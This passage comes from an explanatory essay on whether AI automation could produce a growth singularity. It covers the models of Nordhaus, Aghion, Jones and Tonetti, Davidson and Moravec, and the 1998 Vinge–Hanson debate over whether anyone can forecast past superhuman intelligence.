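|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the start | 1.5 times | 5.0 times | 8.4 times |
| 1,000,000 times the start | 1.5 times | 126 times | 9,100 times |

In the first column, the first hundredfold increase in computing brings nearly all the benefit, and a further ten-thousandfold increase adds almost nothing. Workers' share of income approaches 100 percent, and their wages rise about 2.4-fold while output rises by about half. After that, wages and output rise further only if something other than computing improves.

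The result therefore depends almost entirely on the elasticity, and a value above one is a stronger assumption than it looks. With a value of one or less, output falls to zero if either input is missing. Above one, machines can produce everything without workers, though output may be low. In the function with an elasticity of 1.25, an economy that lost its whole workforce at the start would still make about half a percent of its former output. Nordhaus's conclusion that a singularity requires AI to cover all human activities, from bedtime stories to the care of patients, is thus already built into his mathematics. *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) reaches a similar condition in a model of many linked industries, where output cannot explode unless a finite amount of some other commodity can completely replace labour.

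Machines would also have to replace energy, land and raw materials, since Nordhaus includes these in L. He responds to the worry about physical limits by pointing to computers. ENIAC, one of the earliest, drew about 150 kilowatts, and the energy needed for a single operation has since fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. But computing is an especially favourable example, as the energy needed to smelt a tonne of steel has fallen far less. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which land takes 5 percent of income and has an elasticity of substitution of one with everything else. Full automation still makes growth more than ten times faster, but the growth rate then levels off.

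### Growth without a superhuman mind

Even in Nordhaus's accelerating case, growth is finite at every date. Take the point at which capital's share is close to one, ignore depreciation, and let k be the value of s(Y/K) at that point. Then

Y = Y₀ exp[ht + (k/h)(e^(ht) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing power. It comes from the steady growth of A, whereas Kurzweil's came from growing spending on computers.

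Nordhaus puts little emphasis on the fact that growth stays finite. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that he does not distinguish between growth that reaches infinity at a definite date and growth that never does. He may not need to for his purposes, since either would push the economy's growth rate past 20 percent a year.

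To reach infinity at a definite date, Nordhaus's model would need a further loop in which higher output makes technology improve faster. In his model, A improves by 10 percent a year however fast the economy grows. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) includes such a loop. In that paper, a stock D drives automation and grows according to dD/dt = KD^η, where η is positive. As the explosion approaches, K settles at a fixed fraction s of D, so dD/dt is close to sD^(1+η). This is the equation from the first section with p above 1.

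A constant h also leaves out Good's intelligence explosion. Machines that designed better machines would make h rise, but Nordhaus's result does not depend on that. He discusses superintelligence in words, as the point at which machines would automate old tasks faster than people could think of new ones, but his equations contain no measure of intelligence. A and K could describe a brilliant artificial scientist or a very large number of simple, cheap programs, and growth would accelerate equally in both cases if the elasticity were above one. If it were below one, even a superhuman mathematician would add little to growth in an economy short of nurses and builders.

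## Growth theory: two kinds of growth explosion

Nordhaus assumed that information capital improves at a fixed rate, and did not model where the improvement comes from. Growth theorists treat new ideas as something an economy produces with researchers and equipment, much as it produces cars. Machines can then take over research as well as factory work, and better machines can help invent still better ones. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used models of this kind to give "singularity" two exact meanings:

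- In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date.
- In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

The double exponential curve in the first section is Type I, and the curves with p above 1 are Type II. Nordhaus's accelerating economy is also Type I. The three economists put Kurzweil's prediction in Type I and Vinge's in Type II. A jump to a faster but steady growth rate is neither type, so Hanson's economy that doubles every 18 months would not qualify, even if it greatly changed people's lives.

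### An economy made of tasks

In these models, output combines many tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. Automation means a machine takes over a task from people. The elasticity of substitution now measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Aghion and colleagues think it is normally below one, because a car with a better engine still needs brakes.

As in Nordhaus's model, an elasticity of substitution below one puts a ceiling on output. With a value of 0.5 and two equally important tasks, output does not quite double even if machines become a million times better at one of them.

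Almost complete automation therefore need not cause a growth explosion. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the economy approaches full automation without reaching it. Growth settles at about 2 percent a year. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are scarce and everything else depends on them. This result fails if machines take over tasks too fast relative to investment, and capital's share can then go to 100 percent. In another simulation, growth accelerates while capital's share stays constant.

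### When machines do all the production

Suppose that machines can do every task in producing goods. Labour then drops out, and output depends only on capital K and its productivity A:

Y = AK.

Capital builds up as in Nordhaus's model, so it grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is the share of output that the economy invests and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If A grows at the rate g, output grows at

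g + sA − δ.

The growth rate keeps rising because A does, but it is finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion. Nordhaus's economy approaches the same equation, but only if the elasticity is above one. Here the elasticity between tasks can have any value, because no task needs a person.

The acceleration can be slow. Suppose technology improves by 2 percent a year, the economy invests 20 percent of its output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital initially produces a third of a unit of output a year. Growth starts at 2 + 6.7 − 5 = 3.7 percent. It reaches about 10 percent after 35 years, when a unit of capital produces twice as much, and passes Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent after about 62 years.

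### When machines do all the research

Automating research has a stronger effect, because the machines then raise A itself. In this example, people still produce the goods, but machines produce all the new ideas:

dA/dt = KA^φ.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make the next one easier. If it is negative, ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

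Capital grows along with ideas, because better ideas raise output and part of the output becomes new capital. To see what happens, replace K with A:

dA/dt = A^(1+φ).

This is the equation from the first section with p = 1 + φ. Integrating it in the same way from a starting value A₀ shows that, if φ is positive, A becomes infinite at

t = 1/(φA₀^φ).

A initially grows at the rate A₀^φ, so the date is 1/(φ × the starting growth rate). For φ = 0.5 and a starting rate of 2 percent a year, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years.

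| Years from the start | Growth rate of A | A, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 |
| 98 | 100% | 2,500 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite |

In this example, growth takes 90 years to reach 20 percent, compared with 62 years in the Type I example. The types classify explosions by how they end, so knowing the type isn't enough to predict how soon people would notice one.

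Replacing K with A was a shortcut, since capital takes time to build up. Aghion and colleagues show that A still reaches infinity in finite time without this shortcut. In suitable units, and ignoring depreciation, ideas grow at the rate (K/A) × A^φ and capital grows at the rate A/K. The product of the two rates is A^φ. Because ideas grow faster than capital, their growth rate must be more than the square root of that product, A^(φ/2). Even growth at exactly A^(φ/2) would give p = 1 + φ/2, which is above 1 whenever φ is positive.

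### Explosions with people still at work

When the elasticity between tasks is exactly one, output can become infinite while people still do many of the tasks. Let machines do a fraction α of the tasks in production and a fraction β of those in research, and keep the numbers of workers and researchers constant. Leaving out constants,

Y = A^η K^α

dA/dt = K^β A^φ,

where η (eta) is how strongly ideas raise output. In the long run, 1 percent more ideas supports η/(1 − α) percent more capital, because extra capital also produces some of the output that people invest in further capital. And 1 percent more capital leads eventually to β/(1 − φ) percent more ideas. Following the loop all the way round, growth is explosive, and of Type II, if

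[η/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)] > 1.

If α, β and φ are all one half, the left-hand side is 2η, so any η above one half is enough. Machines then do only half the tasks in production and half in research.

The same condition shows what happens when ideas get harder to find. Suppose φ is −2 and η is 1. If machines do all the research but people make all the goods, the left-hand side is only a third, and there is no explosion. If machines do the same share of tasks in research and production, growth explodes once that share passes three quarters. Automating production can therefore make up for diminishing returns in research, because it gives research far more equipment. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating research may not transform growth by itself, whereas machines that can produce more machines would.

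These results depend on the elasticity being one. If it is below one, the tasks that people still do eventually limit growth, and only full automation produces an explosion. If it is above one in research, output can become infinite without any further automation, because research doesn't require human researchers.

### Superintelligence and physical work

None of these examples needs an intelligence explosion, so Aghion and colleagues add one separately. They divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones, and let an AI system improve its own productivity at cognitive tasks according to

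dC/dt = C^(1+ω),

where C is that productivity. If ω (omega) is positive, C becomes infinite at a finite date, for the same reason that A did.

An intelligence explosion might raise economic output only a little. If physical tasks are essential, even an infinitely intelligent machine has to wait for someone or something to lay the bricks. For output to explode as well, the machine has to keep finding ways to make physical work much more productive. One equation in the paper allows physical productivity to rise without limit, while a footnote gives the alternative, in which it has a maximum. Good's intelligence explosion and Nordhaus's economic singularity are therefore separate events, and whether the first leads to the second depends on what is assumed about how much thinking can improve physical productivity.

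### What could hold growth back

Aghion and colleagues' most developed objection is that some essential tasks may be very hard to improve. They compare Colossus, a British codebreaking machine of 1943, with the fastest supercomputer of 2016, which did about 180 billion times as many operations per second. Power plants have improved only modestly over the same period, and thermodynamics limits how much of their heat they can turn into work. A plant that already turns half its heat into electricity can't double its efficiency. If the elasticity is below one, growth comes to depend on improving the power plants rather than the computers.

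An efficiency limit on an essential task would rule out Type II, but the paper still allows for fast growth. The economy could grow by making more of everything, as long as machines can do the task and there are enough materials, land and fuel. For example, machines could build and run more power plants without human help, even if each plant is no more efficient than the last.

Another objection is that good ideas may run out. Research seems to be getting harder, which points to a low or negative φ. This may be partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything, and an AI system that can absorb far more of what is known might avoid this problem. But if people found the easy ideas first, a better researcher "wouldn't change what is in the pond". The same could be true of the search for better AI, in which case ω would be zero or less and the intelligence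 explosion would die out. But as the example with φ = −2 showed, diminishing returns stop an explosion in output only if the loop through production is too weak to make up for them.

They also consider incentives. Suppose that each innovation takes two steps, that machines do the first almost instantly, and that people must do the second. Every new product would soon lose its market to the next one, so nobody could profit from paying for the human step, and innovation would taper off. This is less of a threat if machines can do both steps or if governments pay for research.

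### Weak links

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". He expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it could well speed up growth, but gradually. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, concludes that growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on what else is in short supply.

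Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. With an elasticity e below one, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(e/(1 − e)).

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of GDP | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
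| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All but a twentieth of the economy | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only 19 percent larger. Spread over twenty years, that gain would add less than one percentage point a year to growth.

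The table also shows that the result is sensitive to the elasticity. The paper cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour in past data, and at 0.5 the gain from cognitive work is already 50 percent. The calculation holds technology constant, but unlimited cognitive work would include unlimited scientists, whose discoveries would add to the 19 percent.

### An explosion that takes forty years

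The full model includes those discoveries. Better ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti first measured this process in the past and found that if the set of automated tasks in American business had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines improve much faster than people do, so most of the gain comes from automating more tasks.

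The authors asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call "heroic." It estimated that the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If tasks had moved to machines at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, that minimum would be only 0.1 points.

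Whether growth explodes depends on one number, Φ (capital phi), which measures the strength of the whole loop:

Φ = [1/(1 − φ)] × [θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s)].

Here θ_L and θ_K are how many percent better people and machines, respectively, get at their tasks when ideas increase by 1 percent, and s is now capital's long-run share of income. Growth explodes if the expression is above 1. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2 and θ_L at 0.5, and s/(1 − s) comes to about 0.57. They then consider two cases.

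If machines keep improving as they have across American business, θ_K is 4.13 and Φ is 0.95. Growth rises to just 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than they would be without any acceleration. But growth is very slowly approaching 19 percent a year, and raising θ_K by 7 percent would push Φ past the threshold of 1.

If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06. In the simulation, growth then approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A single equation with the same Φ and starting growth would reach infinity in about 22 years. The simulation takes about 40 because weak links hold growth back until machines have taken over nearly all of them. The calendar dates mean little, since the simulation starts in 2020 with growth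 of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate.

The numbers are also still changing. The March 2026 draft describes them as preliminary, and by July Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reported 13 percent growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario. In slides for a February talk, Jones summed up the model as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!"

### An explosion that takes six years

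Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find much faster growth. They model research as a network of sectors in which discoveries in one make research in the others more productive. Better AI software, for example, can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI software. They also include an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. For growth to be explosive in their model, the two kinds of feedback together must be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

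Small effects outside software research can turn gains that die out into gains that grow, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 1 percent more research effort improves AI software by 0.8 percent, and that AI does all the software research, so software that is 1 percent better supplies 1 percent more effort. An initial improvement of 1 percent leads to another of 0.8 percent, then 0.64 percent, and the gains die out. Now suppose that the better software also speeds up chip design and earns money for more computers, which adds another 0.3 percent to research effort. Each improvement of 1 percent then leads to another of 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 percent, and the gains grow.

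Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Estimates of whether each loop is strong enough rest on judgement. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated Will AI Progress Accelerate* draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists. It gives about a 50 percent chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating progress, about 65 percent for better chip technology alone, and about 80 percent for producing more chips. The software loop is the least certain of the three, but it could start soonest because it needs no new factories.

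### What separates the two forecasts

Davidson and colleagues differ from Jones and Tonetti more in where automation begins and how fast it spreads than in how they treat weak links, or bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the wider disagreement largely to weak links, but Davidson and colleagues also allow for them, and Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion once machines can do everything.

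Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, so research is automated no sooner than nursing or plumbing. Davidson and colleagues treat software research as a separate sector that can be fully automated while people still do almost everything else. In the Jones and Tonetti table, perfect software is worth about 1 percent of GDP because it is just another product, while in the network model it also improves the next generation of AI.

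The assumed pace of automation is also very different. By ChatGPT's estimates, the tasks left to people in American business shrank by about 1.7 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti's faster case starts at 4 percent a year, which would halve the remaining human tasks in 17 years. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because the author thinks automation will come earlier than that.

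Electricity and computers each took decades to spread because firms had to reorganise around them, which supports the slower pace for the economy as a whole. This history is a worse guide to AI research, where the work already happens on computers and the companies that build the new tools are also the first to use them. A very fast explosion in AI software followed by a much slower one in the economy would be consistent with much of both papers. The six-year result also requires the gains from software to reach other sectors and machines to quickly take over the remaining tasks.

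### What an explosion in AI research would look like

Davidson and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. This creates the feedback loop but does not show that it is strong enough to cause an explosion. Research could double in speed once and then continue at a new steady pace, whereas in an explosion the pace would have to keep rising, with each gain leading to another at least as large.

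AI research may also have weak links of its own, such as inventing new methods. Suppose a research project is a series of steps, and AI instantly completes the ones that used to take half the total time. The project then takes half as long, and further improvement at those steps won't make it any faster. If AI takes over more steps until only a tenth of the original work is left, research goes ten times as fast as it did at the start. Whether each new generation of models improves at the steps people still do, such as inventing a training method as good as a human one it has never seen, would therefore be a better test than a one-off doubling of research speed.

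## Can anyone see past it, and does growth become infinite?

Economists who build growth models assume they can write equations for a world run by machines and work out what happens in it. Vinge doubted that anyone could. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully had run into "an opaque wall across the future". Kurzweil thinks people can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and he makes many. For example, in *So what is the singularity?* (2005), he predicts that machine intelligence will match human intelligence within 25 years and then soar past it, partly because machines can share knowledge instantly.

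Vinge and Kurzweil agree on the second question, whether growth becomes infinite, although economists have placed them on opposite sides of that one too.

### The debate of 1998

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Anyone could then join the discussion for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for future-technology enthusiasts. Vinge noticed that people he had talked to before usually doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, while these commentators mostly accepted that such machines were possible and disputed the claim that nobody could know what would follow.

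In his own comment, Hanson objected to Vinge's suggestion that people would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand people. He thought this ranked minds on a single scale and overlooked the step that matters, the ability to handle abstract ideas, which people have and goldfish lack. He argued that even a very stupid computer can follow almost anything explained to it in enough detail. Understanding posthumans might require concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw little reason why people couldn't learn them. No one person would have to grasp everything, since groups already manage systems too complex for any one member to understand. He expected the future to get gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it does now, with no point beyond which they could foresee nothing.

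Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared people with computers. A computer differs in kind from a wristwatch, but a machine with 16 megabytes of memory differs only in size from one with 4 kilobytes, even though it can do far more. Sullivan saw no evidence for another difference in kind above the human level. He thought a broad-minded person could understand anything a superhuman mind did, given enough time and data. That condition matters a great deal for forecasting, because an explanation that took ten thousand years to read would satisfy Sullivan's claim but wouldn't help anyone who wanted to know what was coming.

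The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people can predict what a mind will do without understanding it from the inside. If a superintelligence's goal were to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, people could predict that it would rearrange matter to that end, even if they had no idea what the pleasure would feel like. Bostrom expected the builders' values to shape the future in this way, unless they made a serious mistake and gave the machine values they had not intended. He also thought it fairly safe to predict that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He pointed out that if, as Vinge claimed, nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make that world a good one, because nobody can tell which present actions would help.

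The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a future is predictable to the extent that people have grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the news could say that it was very likely. Physics provides such grounds too. A signal that travelled faster than light would allow messages into the past, so probably no mind will ever send one. People can also discover new limits without new physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers used facts known since the 1920s to show that nothing can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen was much less confident about predicting political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even now.

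### Do economics and selection still apply?

Physical limits rule out some futures but leave an enormous number open. Forecasters need principles about behaviour to narrow them further, and Hanson relied on competition and selection.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the email list, defended that approach by comparing people to insects, an analogy usually used against it. Insects do not understand people, but evolution has given them a working model of a world that includes people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is also the right response to a person with a net. Lice and cockroaches live off people without knowing what a person is. Finney suggested that people might similarly predict the few aspects of posthuman behaviour that their own concepts cover.

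The analogy also shows when this kind of prediction fails. A butterfly's instincts help it escape a person with a net because that person behaves like any other large animal. They don't protect it from insecticide or a farmer who ploughs up the meadow, because nothing in its evolutionary past resembled either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a fervent advocate of the Singularity, denied that the principles would survive. He thought deliberate design by a superintelligence would override anything natural selection had produced. He also raised questions about game theory, the mathematics of how agents with different aims deal with one another. He asked whether superintelligences would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and whether there would be more than one of them.

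These are the right questions, because economics is about many agents competing for scarce things. If a single mind ran everything, it would have no rivals to trade with, and a forecast based on wages or market prices would be useless. Bostrom's forecast, which is based on the mind's values, could still hold. He agreed that economic reasoning would help if several independent agents were competing, but he suspected there might be only one. Scarcity would be harder to eliminate than competition, since even a single mind would have limited matter and energy.

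### How far Vinge retreated

Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past. He called this the mild form of his view and still thought it very credible.

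His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he admitted that this depended on his assumptions about superhuman minds. He pictured them as like distributed computer systems, whose parts can merge, split and change size. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also come to find a tamer picture more plausible. In it, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person's, but it sits on top of vast unconscious machinery, so the creature seems like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People could presumably talk to it about its aims and decisions, even if neither side could say where its ideas came from.

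Hanson had complained that many of Vinge's fans used the word "unknowable" to stop others from thinking about the subject, and asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge did not quite do that, but he said he liked to speculate about superhumans himself. If the transition were slow, he added, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". He even attached a detailed scenario of life beyond the singularity, which he had written in 1996. It described a worldwide network of thinking nodes that exchange knowledge as freely as bacteria exchange genes, and that combine and divide as companies do. Nodes that lose a competition keep contributing what they know, so this world need not be cruel.

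One participant, Michael Lorrey, proposed replacing the wall with a horizon. He argued that people will become more intelligent as they approach the Singularity, so the limit of what they can understand will keep moving away from them. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see it that way, but he still preferred "singularity" because "horizon" suggests that someone remains the same person throughout. A child develops from a four-cell embryo, but the change is so large that he thought it strange to describe it as the embryo moving past a horizon.

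That reply reflects much of the difference between Vinge and Kurzweil. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and remain human, so the people now trying to see past the singularity will be the ones living after it. Vinge thinks those living after it may be too different to count as the same people. Better forecasting could not settle this disagreement about personal identity.

In a message to the list, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and argued instead about timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would grant that a billion years of technology could produce minds and worlds that are very hard to imagine. Vinge's radical claim was that this much change would take only a few years once superhuman machines existed, because machines can run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson answered that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand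 years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had sped up greatly over the previous century without much effect on progress.

Finney replied that computers still did a tiny share of the world's thinking and might do most of it within a few decades. Hanson said that even then, if the world's total computing power kept growing at its usual pace, the result might be a doubling every two years, which was perhaps too slow for what Vinge had in mind. The history Hanson appealed to is fairly weak evidence, because throughout it people had to decide what to compute and what to do with the answers.

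Vinge offered no model of the timing. Hanson eventually gave up, writing "Uncle" and complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, since the mild claim is also that the changes will be harder to understand than earlier ones. But that is a difference of degree, and Kurzweil could accept it without withdrawing any of his predictions.

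### What would settle the dispute over prediction

People could test the mild claim by recording forecasts and scoring them later. If Vinge is right, forecasts that reach past the arrival of superhuman minds should do clearly worse than forecasts over equally long earlier periods. If the strong claim is right, forecasts past that point should do no better than guesses, except where physics rules something out.

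Hanson's claim that people could learn the new concepts would need a different test, in which a superhuman mind tries to teach people those concepts. The teaching would succeed if they could then use what they had learned to predict the mind's next results. A failure would be harder to interpret, because they might only have needed more time.

Chess offers a small version of the problem. An ordinary player cannot predict the moves of a much stronger program, but can confidently predict that it will win. This is the kind of foresight Bostrom described. It works because everyone knows the program's goal is to win, whereas the goals of Vinge's superhumans are among the things in doubt.

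### Moravec's equations

Vinge was much firmer about infinity. In his 1998 replies, he denied three times that his singularity meant anything would become infinite. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had written that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, since something always gets in the way. Vinge agreed, and said the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word he had chosen.

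The following February, equations with Vinge's name on them reached infinity anyway. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the power of computers, V:

V = exp(W).

He was thinking of independent inventions. If a better sorting method halves the work a program has to do and a better circuit design doubles what a chip can do, the combined gain is fourfold. Kurzweil's model assumes only that V is proportional to W.

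What happens next depends on who produces the knowledge. If a constant number of people do it at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 in suitable units. So W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law. If computers do it alone, at a rate proportional to their power, then

dW/dt = V = exp(W).

Multiplying both sides by exp(−W) and integrating gives exp(−W) = −t, and so

V = −1/t and W = log(−1/t).

Time is negative here and counts up to zero, when both power and knowledge become infinite.

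Moravec considered a mixture most realistic. People keep working at their steady pace and computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1).

To see how this would look to people living through it, suppose computing power doubles every two years when people do all the research. In the table, a V of 1 means that computers add as much knowledge as people do.

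| Years before infinity | V when people and computers both do research | V when only people do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/1,023 | 1/1,024 |
| 10 | 1/31 | 1/32 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 0.97 |

In this model, computers are only 3 percent ahead of Moore's law ten years before the singularity. Two years before it, they contribute as much to research as humans do. A long record of steady progress is therefore almost no help in predicting an explosion. Predicting one requires an estimate of how much of the research computers already do.

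Moravec thought V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through a growing stock of it may take more and more computation. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. Knowledge still became infinite with V = exp(√W), but grew exponentially with V = W. Then he tried V = W², reasoning that knowledge might increase both the power of each computer and the number of computers. Knowledge now followed W = tan(t), which becomes infinite when t reaches about 1.57. This surprised him, because he had expected no infinities in that range. By 2003 he had worked out that knowledge becomes infinite if V is proportional to any power of W above one.

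### Kurzweil's reply

Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge later discussed these equations, and Sandberg quotes part of what Kurzweil wrote. Kurzweil found it hard to justify "on theoretical grounds" that knowledge should grow at a rate equal to its size raised to a power greater than one. He thought he could justify a rate equal to its size times the logarithm of its size, which keeps growth finite and has the same form as his n log n rule for the value of a network.

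This puts Kurzweil's formula just short of those that reach infinity in finite time. Moravec found that squaring the bracket in the double exponential equation, dW/dt = W(1 + log W), gives W = exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1. Raising the bracket to the power 1.1 also makes W infinite, but not until t = 10. So for growth to stay finite, the value of knowledge would have to rise with its logarithm and no faster. Metcalfe's law, a rival rule that puts the value of a network at n², would give dW/dt = W² and a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil has a fair argument that Metcalfe's law overstates the value, but that isn't enough to establish that the true value follows a logarithm so exactly.

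His other objection, that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a finite universe, counts equally against a double exponential. Sandberg gives a physical limit of about 10^43 bits on the information a device weighing one kilogram and measuring one metre can hold. A device that started with one bit and followed the double exponential from the first section would reach that limit at t = 4.6. Both curves have to fail somewhere, so a physical limit doesn't show which of them describes growth up to that limit.

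### When spending responds to knowledge

Sandberg raised a more serious doubt about Kurzweil's own model, in which spending on computing grows regardless of knowledge. He concluded that any feedback from knowledge to spending would produce a finite-time singularity.

Even weak feedback can make knowledge infinite in a finite time. Suppose that spending rises by 0.1 percent whenever knowledge, W, rises by 1 percent. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to W^1.1. If it starts by growing 10 percent a year, it becomes infinite after 100 years.

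Kurzweil cannot easily deny the feedback, because he describes it in words. Under his law of accelerating returns, people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more effective. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to his book, he adds that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow. The equations on the next page stay finite only because they leave out this link.

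The claim that "any" feedback makes growth infinite is too strong. If spending rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, the equation would again be W log W and growth would stay finite. Diminishing returns, where each extra dollar of research buys less knowledge than the last, could also cancel the effect.

The history of computing suggests that diminishing returns might keep growth finite. In the 1998 debate, Hanson doubted that doubling the number of people in computer research would halve the time hardware takes to double in speed. In his original comment, he had pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design problems got harder too. So Kurzweil may well be right that growth stays finite, although his model leaves out diminishing returns.

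### Type I and Type II

In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues classed Vinge's prediction as Type II, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date, and Kurzweil's as Type I, in which output stays finite. They rightly hedged, writing only that each man "appears" to expect this.

Vinge's essay contains no equations, and its "exponential runaway", taken literally, would stay finite. In the passage closest to a model, he says that more intelligent entities would create still more intelligent ones on a still shorter time scale. This fits steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many of which would take two years in total. It also fits steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose total grows without limit, so there would be no date at which growth became infinite. A Type II explosion also concerns economic output, which his essay does not forecast. And he had denied the infinity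 in writing almost twenty years before the footnote.

The footnote cites mathematics by other people for the Type II case, including the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 model Sandberg describes. The model assumes that once machines reach human level, people spend a fixed sum each year on adding them to the community of computer scientists, and that a larger community makes computing power per dollar double faster. At one level of spending, the community becomes infinite in less than five years. At a hundredth of that level, it still takes only about 21 years. Vinge may have had something like this in mind, but his essay does not commit him to it.

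The label for Kurzweil fits better, because a double exponential is Type I by definition. But it fits computing power more clearly than output. In his appendix, spending on computers grows at a constant percentage rate, and he describes the economy's growth as exponential, which is neither type. Aghion and colleagues also treat him inconsistently, since their introduction cites him, along with Good and Vinge, for unbounded growth in finite time.

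### What would settle the dispute over infinity

Nobody will ever observe infinite growth, but evidence can show which equation fits the growth before some limit stops it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* points out that in the model Aghion and colleagues use for a self-improving machine, the outcome depends on the returns to scale, and increasing returns lead to infinity. Kurzweil's n log n is an exception because its returns increase too slowly to reach infinity.

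The most direct evidence would be a series of doubling times for knowledge from a period when machines do nearly all the research. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than one, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If growth is double exponential, doubling times also shrink, but by a smaller proportion each time, roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4.

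These patterns can mislead early on. With a power of 1.1, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. In the other series, the second doubling takes 50 percent less time than the first, so the curve that never reaches infinity seems to accelerate much faster. Its doubling times shrink by less than 7 percent per step only after the fourteenth doubling, when the quantity has grown about 16,000-fold.

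## Do economic data show a singularity coming?

Nobody can yet measure how fast knowledge doubles when machines do nearly all the research. Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in statistics that the American government collects. In his model, if an economy is coming to depend on information capital, several ordinary measures should start to change decades before growth takes off. He checked seven of these measures in 2015. Five pointed away from an economic singularity, and the two that pointed towards one were changing very slowly.

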